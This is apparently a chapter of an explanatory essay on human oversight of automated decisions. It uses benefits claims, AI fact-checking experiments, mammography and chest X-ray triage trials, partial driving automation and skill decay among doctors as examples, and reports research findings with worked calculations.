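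In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise the assumption behind the Fitts list. They argue that combining people and machines does not reliably produce the strengths of both, and may produce the weaknesses of both. They also point out that people do more than improve accuracy. For example, they may keep things running when the machine fails, slow a process down, or treat the person affected with dignity. Someone who compares only error rates could assign part of the decision to the machine without noticing that these other jobs will no longer be done.

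The objection is strongest when nobody can intervene in the machine's part. ACC's front-line staff do not approve each automatic acceptance, but managers can change the thresholds, checkers can refer a doubtful acceptance for reassessment, and ACC can revoke cover later. These powers give people meaningful control over a system whose mistakes are mostly minor and reversible. They would be much too slow for a border gate that admitted someone dangerous, because it may be too late to correct the mistake by the time a checker finds it.

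## Which cases should the machine decide alone?

In selective automation, the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. ACC's software, for example, decides the claims that score above a threshold and leaves the others entirely to staff. ACC moved its threshold several times to suit its workload. A better rule is to let the machine decide a case alone when it is more likely than a person to get that case right.

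This comparison can favour the machine on some cases even if people are more accurate overall. If a benefits program rates a claim 96% likely to be valid, and officers get 92% of such claims right, the agency should let the program pay the claim. If the program rates a claim only 60% likely to be valid, and officers get 85% of such claims right, an officer should decide.

### What a confidence rating has to mean

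The rule works only if the ratings are calibrated, which means that 96% of the claims rated 96% really are valid. If θ is the rating, and ω is 1 for a valid claim and 0 for an invalid one, then

Pr(ω = 1 | θ) = θ.

A program's raw scores often fail this test, but an agency can correct them. To do so, it groups past claims with known answers by raw score, then replaces each score with the share of valid claims in its group.

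A calibrated program can still be useless. If 65% of claims are valid, a program that gives every claim a 65% chance of being valid is perfectly calibrated but does not separate valid claims from invalid ones. Selective automation also requires many of the ratings to be close to 0% or 100%.

Two decisions made with equal confidence may need different treatment, because a mistake in one can do more harm than a mistake in the other. Suppose, as before, that a wrong refusal does £2,000 of harm, a wrong payment does £200, and a check costs £10 of an officer's time. Paying a claim that is 97% likely to be valid risks £6 of harm on average, less than the cost of a check. Refusing a claim that is 97% likely to be invalid risks £60, so a check that removed half of that risk would be worth making.

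### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have built systems that learn from data which cases to hand over. In the approach known as learning to defer, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag set out in 2020, the system sets r to 1 if it hands a case to a person and to 0 if it decides the case itself. Training then looks for the predictions and the values of r that minimise the average of

(1 − r) × (machine's error) + r × (person's error).

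Training both together lets the machine specialise in cases that people find hard. But the method assumes that a person's error on a case doesn't depend on which other cases they receive, and officers who are left with only the doubtful claims may judge them differently.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, measured how people respond instead of assuming it. They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated rating that it is x likely to be true. The machine alone is right with probability x if it calls the statement true and 1 − x if it calls it false, so it should decide alone when

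max{x, 1 − x} > V(x).

A perfectly rational person who is shown the machine's rating would never be less accurate than the machine, because they could always copy the rating. If accuracy is the only concern, letting the machine decide some cases alone is therefore useful only because real people make poor use of its ratings.

The statements in the experiment came from a database of about 42,000 sentences based on Wikipedia, 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the statements without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its ratings against the database's answers. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's rating and could search the web. They learned the right answer after each judgment and earned more for being accurate.

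People who saw the AI's ratings were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI rated a statement 50% likely to be true, it was no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. When the rating was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to copy it. So the best policy was for the AI to decide those statements alone and for people to decide the rest with the ratings in view. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that this policy would give the right answer 75.1% of the time.

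In September 2024, researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. Under each policy, every participant judged eight of the statements that the policy left to people. The researchers then combined these results with the AI's known accuracy on the other statements.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without ratings | 67.3% | 68.9% |
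| People decide everything, with one of three broad ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, with exact ratings | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without ratings | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with ratings | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and people shown exact ratings by 2.6, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Showing people the ratings for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A rating of 45% or 60% was apparently of little use to people. Combining the AI's ratings with people's own estimates by the best available formula would have achieved about 75.3%, so a more elaborate collaboration could have added little.

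Accuracy improved modestly, but people did much less work. They had to judge fewer than half of the statements, and the average human time per statement, including those the AI decided, fell from about 45 seconds to about 20.

People lost accuracy on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Selective automation helped by stopping them from overruling the AI where it was usually right. Complacency was a smaller problem. People spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50%, the kind of drop in effort that Dell'Acqua looked for in recruiters, but this did little damage to the quality of their information.

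Another way to stop them might be to exaggerate the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this could raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the exaggerated ratings. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than with honest ratings.

The experiment also shows that forecasts can be far off when they assume fixed behaviour. In the policy with three broad ratings, people saw 24%, 57% or 81%. A forecast based on people who saw no ratings put their accuracy at 61% for the lowest rating and 74% for the highest. They scored 73% and 78%, very close to the forecasts from V(x). The V(x) method assumes that accuracy depends only on the rating a person sees, but people without ratings did slightly better than it predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too.

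An agency should copy the method but set its own thresholds. Letting a machine decide at 69% confidence made sense because the members of the public who would otherwise have decided were right less than 69% of the time. It would be reckless if the alternative were an expert who was right 95% of the time. Experts may also respond differently to ratings. In earlier work by Agarwal and other colleagues, professional radiologists judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. To set a threshold, an agency would first have to let its own officers decide claims at every level of confidence, with the ratings in view, and measure how often they were right.

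### What happens as the machine improves

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024, but the models of 2026 are much better. Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements and the values of V(x) from 2024. With web search, the newer model was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best division of work still sent 13.9% of statements to people, but raised accuracy only to 86.7%. If people had made every decision while seeing the model's ratings, accuracy would have fallen to 83.0%.

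People judged the roughly one in seven statements that the model was unsure of, but they were hardly more accurate on these than the model was. At the same rates, officers at a benefits agency would review 1,390 of every 10,000 claims to prevent about 30 errors. If each review cost £10, preventing one error would cost over £450, which is worth paying to avoid a wrong refusal but not a wrong payment.

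The model's real accuracy is probably higher. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent mistakes and judged that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. Such faults also distort the calibration, because a model that is right when the database is wrong will receive a lower confidence rating than it deserves. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a much better model as they did to GPT-4o, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with such a model.

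### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A trial of breast-cancer screening in southwest Sweden used an AI's confidence more cautiously, to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains how the sorting worked. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the software could also mark suspicious areas. The researchers call the scores calibrated, by which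 they mean that roughly a tenth of scans should receive each score, not that a score of 9 means a 90% chance of cancer.

Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed anyone, so the number of interval cancers is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction, but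 the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%, and it showed this. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

So the AI group did at least as well with little more than half the work. The trial introduced the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, which makes it harder to tell why. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, had hoped that the scores would make use of the prevalence effect, with radiologists raising fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and missing fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk.

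The radiologists did not always follow the software. They were told to call back every woman whose scan was in the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of those women. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could still come to rely too much on the AI, particularly if trials show it to be safe.

### Clearing scans that nobody reads

A person still read every scan in the Swedish trial. Lång and colleagues' interim results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group give some idea of what those readings achieved.

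| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |

If the software had cleared every scan that scored 7 or less, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings and might have missed six of the 244 cancers they found. At Lång and colleagues' assumed rate of 50 scans an hour, radiologists spent about 600 hours finding those six, or 100 hours per cancer. For scans that scored 8 or 9, they spent about four hours per cancer. The low-risk scans may have contained more than six cancers, since radiologists who expect one cancer in 5,000 scans are likely to overlook some.

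A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which AI alone cleared low-risk breast scans. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI labelled 19,917 of 31,301 scans normal and sent the rest to two radiologists, who read them with its help. The comparison strategy involved 62,602 readings, two per scan, so people also read the scans that the AI cleared. The trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces, reports 64% less work for radiologists and an increase in detected cancers from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But the strategy also called back about 15% more women, roughly seven for each additional cancer it found, and the researchers could not show that its recall rate was acceptably close to the standard one.

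Some software already has permission to clear scans without a radiologist. ChestLink, made by the company Oxipit, writes the report itself when it rates a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves all other X-rays to radiologists. It received the European CE mark in March 2022, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* calls this the first CE mark for a fully autonomous AI application in medical imaging.

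ACC's software is also one-sided, but wrongly accepting a claim usually costs some money. Wrongly calling a scan normal can leave a patient with an untreated disease and no reason to ask for a second opinion, so software that clears scans needs a much stricter threshold.

RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients that examined how many chest X-rays AI could safely clear. Radiologists had classified 730 of the X-rays as unremarkable. MedImaging reports that the AI could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of these while catching at least 98% of the X-rays with findings. The higher figure must correspond to the 98% detection rate, at which the AI would correctly clear about 385 X-rays and wrongly clear about 25. Roughly one cleared X-ray in 16 would therefore contain a finding, though perhaps a trivial one.

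The AI made fewer critical mistakes than the radiologists did in their original reports, but its mistakes were generally more serious. A confidence rating measures only how often a machine is wrong, so it doesn't show how serious the mistakes are.

### When the confidence is misplaced

Even with perfectly calibrated ratings, some confident decisions will be wrong. A program that decides 5,000 claims at an average confidence of 98% will get about 100 wrong, and no officer will see any of them. A phone call to the claimant would have exposed some of these mistakes. Selective automation cannot send the wrongly decided claims to an officer, because they look just like the other 4,900 in the program's records.

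Unfamiliar cases are more dangerous, because calibration is only known to hold for the kind of cases used to establish it. For example, if employers change their payslips, the program may rate the affected claims 97% when only 80% of its decisions on them are right, and those claims will bypass the officers who might have noticed the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a problem in a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. But when researchers ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

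An organisation can send unusual-looking cases to people whatever their score, as ACC does with very rare diagnoses. In the Swedish trial, scans that the software failed to process went through standard reading. These precautions work when the software fails visibly or someone has defined what counts as unusual, but not when the program misreads a payslip that it classes as normal.

A single threshold can also treat groups unequally. Suppose a program rates its decisions on 10,000 claims as 95% likely to be right, and 9,500 of them are, so its ratings are calibrated overall. But if 9,000 of the claims come from people with regular jobs and the program gets 96% of those right, it gets only 86% right for the other 1,000, which come from seasonal workers. If officers would get 92% right in both groups, seasonal workers would be better off with an officer.

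The agency could fix this by calibrating the ratings separately for each group, so that seasonal workers' claims would be rated 86% and go to officers. That would prevent about 60 errors among them, but they would then wait longer for their money than everyone else. The British study found no systematic differences between demographic groups. The Swedish researchers could not check for differences by ethnicity because, for privacy reasons, clinics there do not routinely record it.

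### Auditing the cases nobody sees

All these problems arise in cases that people no longer review, so random checks are especially important. An agency could add a small share of the claims its program would decide alone to the officers' ordinary queue, without marking them, and have a specialist determine the right answers afterwards.

The officer's decision matters as much as the specialist's because the rule for automating compares the program with a person. Once the program decides every confident case, the agency stops learning how well people would have done. The audit measures how well both the program and people do, and it provides new answers for recalibrating the ratings.

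An agency that samples extra claims from small groups has to weight each group's results by its true size to get the correct overall error rate. In the example above, it might audit 200 claims from seasonal workers and 200 from everyone else, and find 28 errors in the first set and eight in the second. The raw error rate would be 9%, but the weighted rate would be 5%. The separate results would also show that the program makes errors more than three times as often for seasonal workers.

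Audits are much less useful when errors are rare. Radiologists found one cancer per roughly 5,000 Swedish scans that scored 7 or less. If software had cleared those scans and a hospital audited 300 of them a month, the hospital would expect to find one missed cancer about every 17 months. A screening programme would learn more by using a cancer registry to count interval cancers among all the women whose scans the software had cleared, but it would have to wait up to two years for the results.

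## Can people take control back when they are needed?

Selective automation settles who will decide a case before work on it starts, but other tasks have to pass between machine and person partway through. A car may drive into fog that blocks its cameras, or a benefits agency may discover that last night's update has corrupted its program. In dynamic allocation, a person and a machine hand a task back and forth during operation. This is appealing because the machine does the work while it can handle it, and the person stays in practice by doing some of it. But it is safe only if the person can take over in the time available.

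### Who starts the hand-over?

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* distinguishes adaptable automation, where the user decides when to switch, from adaptive automation, where the system does. A driver can turn off cruise control on seeing a sharp bend, but a driver who waits for an alert depends on the car to detect that it is failing, and sometimes it doesn't. A US investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas began after crashes in which the driving software failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

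The researchers who drew the distinction tested a hybrid in which the system chose the level of automation, but operators could overrule it when they felt the need and had time. The hybrid improved performance in a simulated robotic-arm task, but a driver may not have time to overrule the system.

Adaptive systems often shift work between the person and the machine according to how busy the person is. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much. This should help with boredom, but people are usually busiest when something has gone wrong, so a system that responds only to workload would give more of the task to the machine just when the machine might be the problem.

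How much a person must relearn depends on how fast the situation changes. A driver who has been reading needs to know where the other cars are, how fast they are going and what the road ahead is like. An officer who takes over from a failed program has hours or days, but has more to reconstruct, such as which claims the program had half processed and which letters it had sent.

### Ten minutes of manual work

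Before the work on complacency described in an earlier section, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether switching between manual and automated control itself does harm. In the same flight simulation, 18 people did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, let software do one of them for ten minutes, then took it back for another ten. They repeated this cycle four times, while six others never used the automation. People did better at some of their remaining tasks while the software was helping, although the benefit shrank with practice. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the automated task back.

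These switches were frequent, so people had little time to lose track of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues left open what would happen after longer periods of automation. Even in ten minutes, people lost track of some of what the software was doing. They had to note small deviations in its work and report them afterwards, and they reported between a quarter and a half of these deviations, depending on the task.

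Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, later tested whether a period of manual work makes people better monitors. Over three half-hour sessions of a similar simulation, people monitored an automated engine display while doing the other two tasks themselves. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine display for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. Control groups left it automated throughout.

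Participants in all groups caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a period of manual control caught significantly more failures than before during the remaining 40 minutes or so of monitoring. The results don't show whether this improvement would have lasted until the next day.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. People doing a task by hand see every fault, including those they could leave to the software when supervising it, so the manual period may have worked like the bursts of extra targets given to baggage screeners, by reminding people what faults look like and that they happen. If so, a benefits agency might get a similar effect by planting errors, without taking any work away from its program. But doing the task may also have rebuilt the habit of looking at the display, which planted errors might not do as well.

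Hilburn points out that most of the early evidence for adaptive automation, including evidence that it preserves manual skill, came from control and monitoring tasks. An officer who decides 50 claims by hand each Monday may well check the program better on Tuesday, but that is an extrapolation from those tasks.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If a machine does more of a task, the person has less to do and probably knows less about what is happening. Researchers predict that the person will then perform worse if the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the main evidence for it, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system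 takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action instead of only displaying information, or leaves the person less say at any stage.

The 2014 analysis ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated the ranking with performance. People tended to perform better with more automation while it worked (an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but worse when it broke down and they had to do the task themselves (−0.34). They also tended to know less about the state of the system as automation increased (−0.29).

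People's performance after a breakdown suffered most when the system had moved from helping them understand a situation to choosing what they should do. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between the degree of automation and this performance was −0.90. If officers at a benefits agency may have to manage without a program, this would favour one that gathers payslips and highlights inconsistent dates over one that recommends refusing a claim.

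The correlations measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much. A consistent but tiny loss would produce the same correlation as a catastrophic one, so an agency can't use these figures to calculate whether a more automated system is worth its risks. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, at most six contributed to the figure of −0.90, and most participants were students.

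In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators. The operators worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a plant's control room, with different degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved, which is the opposite of that effect.

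Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures, kept working. Such an aid could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve, just as a working claims program could help an officer deal with a forged payslip. Neither case shows what happens when the aid itself breaks down.

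They had four other objections. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real loss. The experiment also never measured routine performance, so it could not show whether a trade-off existed.

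Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In a response to another critic, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not predict what happens in a control room. That is a fair warning about experiments in which students watch gauges. But the objection about the valve seems to rule out treating their own experiment as a refutation. It is still unknown whether professionals lose as much as students when their automation fails. Researchers on both sides now accept that experiments should include a wider and more realistic range of failures.

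### Taking the wheel

Driving is the most familiar case, and the one where people have the least time to take control back. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts cars into levels from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 to 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operating area and must reach a safe stop by itself if it can't continue.

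A Level 2 driver may get no warning, because noticing trouble is the driver's job, while a Level 3 driver gets a request to take over. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to such requests. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 85 metres in that time.

Average response time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers take back control at their own pace, with no emergency. Half took longer than about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, long enough to travel half a mile. People would probably hurry more in an emergency, but a car that gave everyone five seconds would still be relying on the quicker half of its drivers.

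Drivers can also take hold of the wheel before they regain control of the car. Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control. A driver who takes the wheel within two seconds may have a fast recorded reaction time and still swerve into the next lane.

Two Ford crashes show what can happen when the driver does not respond at all. In February and March 2024, Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact in either crash.

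Other drivers had avoided the same vehicles. In San Antonio, according to the NTSB, a witness changed lanes to miss the stopped car and later saw another vehicle hit it. In Philadelphia, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. It attributed the Philadelphia driver's failure to respond to alcohol impairment, and that driver might have crashed in an ordinary car too. But some people supervising Level 2 systems will be drunk, and a system that lets them feel safe could encourage them to drive.

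These crashes don't show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have now covered a billion miles with it. At the national death rate used in the earlier calculation for self-driving cars, ordinary driving over that distance would involve about 11 deaths. BlueCruise works on highways, which are safer than most roads, so a fair comparison would use a lower number. No one has a reliable count of BlueCruise deaths to compare with that number. The NTSB complained that US rules don't require these cars to record the necessary data and that manufacturers don't always learn of crashes.

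### Watching the driver

Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive by monitoring them. Some systems sense whether the driver's hands are moving the wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. Both measure only signs of attention, so a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else will pass the camera's test.

According to CBT News, the NTSB found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively address distraction and disengagement. The problem goes beyond Ford. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 its lowest grade.

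People also learn which responses a monitoring system accepts. In another 2024 study, IIHS followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over about 12,000 miles, the car gave them nearly 3,900 attention warnings. They typically responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. This kept the warnings from escalating, but a nudge isn't evidence that the driver had looked at the traffic.

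Monitoring might still be better than nothing, and drivers may be more attentive than the crashes suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies, some of which found that drivers glanced away from the road much more when automation was on. That evidence was inconsistent, though, and several studies found that drivers were about as mentally busy with partial automation as when driving by hand. A regulator should therefore judge a monitoring system by whether drivers respond to hazards in time, although this is harder to test than whether they look forward.

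United Nations Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024 and applies in Europe and many other countries, requires Level 2 systems to detect when drivers stop paying attention, warn them with increasing urgency, and bring the car to a stop if they don't respond. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car that signals the driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. The United States has no comparable federal performance standard for partial automation. The NTSB has recommended one but can't require it.

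Ten seconds is enough for most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers but not all, so the automatic stop is an essential part of the design. But a stopped car can also be a hazard, as both Ford crashes show. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted its explanation of why they were stationary, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars had prompted their drivers to take over and got no response.

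A driver can also take over and make things worse. Condon reports that a Tesla hit a house in Texas in 2026 and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but investigators found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which, intentionally or not, overrode the software and left it unable to prevent the crash.

### Why some companies gave up on sharing

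Waymo tried shared driving in the early 2010s, when it was still a Google project. It lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The employees promised to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. The company later reported that one employee had turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour. Google decided that people would trust the technology too much as soon as it worked well, and that a driver who had stopped following the traffic could not take over safely, so it set out to build cars that never needed a driver to take over.

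This removes the hand-over between person and machine, but the machine must then be able to drive without rescue, including when it has to find a safe place to stop. Google was able to wait for that, and its decision has led to Waymo's good safety record on city streets. A company that has to sell cars in the meantime may decide differently. Ford announced in 2016 that it would build a car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. It gave up on that plan, and in 2022 it closed its main self-driving venture to concentrate on systems like BlueCruise.

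Level 2 is also useful to many people who drive long distances, and some of them do watch the road. The argument against Level 2 is that nobody can count on drivers to do this. When a Level 2 car handles almost everything, its driver is in the same position as an officer supervising a nearly perfect program, except that the officer can ask for another hour.

### Losing the skill

A timely warning doesn't help someone who can no longer do the task. Bainbridge described how plant operators lose skills they don't use, and some of the most striking recent evidence of this skill decay comes from doctors.

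In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

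Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so it does not prove that three months of AI made experienced doctors worse. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Workload was one such change. The centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, of which 734 used AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

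The results of examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved alone before AI was introduced. If the AI helped at all, either the doctors had become so much worse that it could not make up the difference, or something else was lowering detection in all examinations. For example, patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

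Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They could have become less motivated to search when the software was off, or grown used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen. A doctor who has stopped looking hard might recover within a day, while one who has forgotten what to look for would need retraining. To tell these apart, a hospital could take the AI away from randomly chosen doctors and measure how quickly their detection recovers.

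### Practising on real cases

The usual remedy for skill decay is regular practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Pilots can also practise emergencies in a simulator, where a mistake hurts nobody. Most other people who supervise machines have no simulator and would have to practise on real cases.

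When people decide some cases themselves for practice, those affected get worse decisions if the machine is better. Dynamic allocation, in which work passes back and forth between person and machine, has this problem in general. The loss in decision quality is small when the two are about equally good, but it grows as the machine improves.

Suppose a benefits agency gives officers a share *s* of all claims to practise on, and its program is unavailable for a share *q*. The program errs at a rate *m*, officers in practice at a rate *e*, and officers out of practice at a higher rate *u*. Counting only errors, practice is worthwhile if

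s(e − m) < q(u − e).

The left side is the number of errors practice adds while the program is working, and the right side is the number it prevents when the program is down. Suppose there are 10,000 claims a year, m is 2%, e is 10% and u is 15%. If officers practise on 500 claims, they make 40 more errors than the program would have. If the program is down for two weeks and they have to decide 400 claims, practice prevents only 20 errors. The two sides would be equal if the program were down for about a month each year.

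The calculation leaves out the possibility that deciding claims by hand also makes officers better at checking the program, as the 1996 flight experiment suggests. If it does, practice could prevent errors all year. An agency would have to measure this effect, because it could change the break-even point a great deal.

Using simple claims with little at stake for practice would reduce the harm from mistakes, but it would prepare officers badly for the unusual situations in which they will be needed most. A claimant whose case was used for practice could also reasonably ask why the agency was willing to risk getting it wrong.

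For decisions made on paper, a better method is for officers to decide practice claims without seeing the program's answer. The agency can then compare the two answers before it sends a letter, and have a specialist decide the claims on which they differ. This protects claimants from mistakes made during practice, though it may delay their decisions, and officers learn quickly when they were wrong. At £10 of an officer's time for each claim, 500 claims would cost £5,000, plus the specialist's time. The same claims could serve as the random audit that selective automation needs.

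Colonoscopy might allow something similar. The software could stay silent while the doctor examines a section of bowel, then point out anything the doctor had passed over. This would lengthen the examination, but the patient would still benefit from the AI. The same approach would not work for driving, because there is no time to compare two opinions about whether to brake.

Practice can preserve only skills that people already have. The Polish doctors learned colonoscopy without AI, and today's claims officers may remember deciding every file themselves. Someone who joins after automation needs to be trained from the beginning and to decide enough cases under supervision to become competent, which takes much more than a few hours a month.

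An agency also needs enough staff to take over when a program fails. If the program decides 90% of claims and the agency has kept only enough officers for the other 10%, those officers can handle only a tenth of the work during a failure, however skilled they are. New Zealand's accident scheme had a mild version of this problem in its first weeks of automation, when the software passed on more claims than staff could process. An agency that intends to fall back on people needs to plan which claims they will decide first and where it will find more officers.

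## What if the system is too fast to check?

Skill and attention don't help a supervisor if decisions arrive faster than anyone can read them. An agency can work out in advance whether it will have this problem. If a program makes R decisions an hour and a proper check takes t minutes, the number of people who have to be checking at any moment is

R × t / 60.

If the agency has only n people, the number of seconds available for each decision is

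3,600 × n / R.

If a program decides 600 claims an hour, an agency would need 100 officers to check each claim for ten minutes. With five officers, it could spend 30 seconds on each claim, which is enough time to read the recommendation but not the file. Grab, the ride-hailing company, would need over 800 people to look at each of its trip allocations for ten seconds.

Sometimes a system is too fast to check only because the organisation has hired too few people. The health insurer Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors working full time for two months to spend five minutes, instead of 1.2 seconds, on each of the refusals that ProPublica reported. That would have been expensive but possible, whereas no firm could hire enough people to check every order in high-frequency trading.

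Knowing how long a proper check takes is harder than counting decisions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to write short computer programs. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not detect, and participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the code. Even so, an organisation that plans its staffing around the average review will allow too little time, because that average includes the quick reviews that miss things. Asking reviewers whether they had enough time may not help either. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

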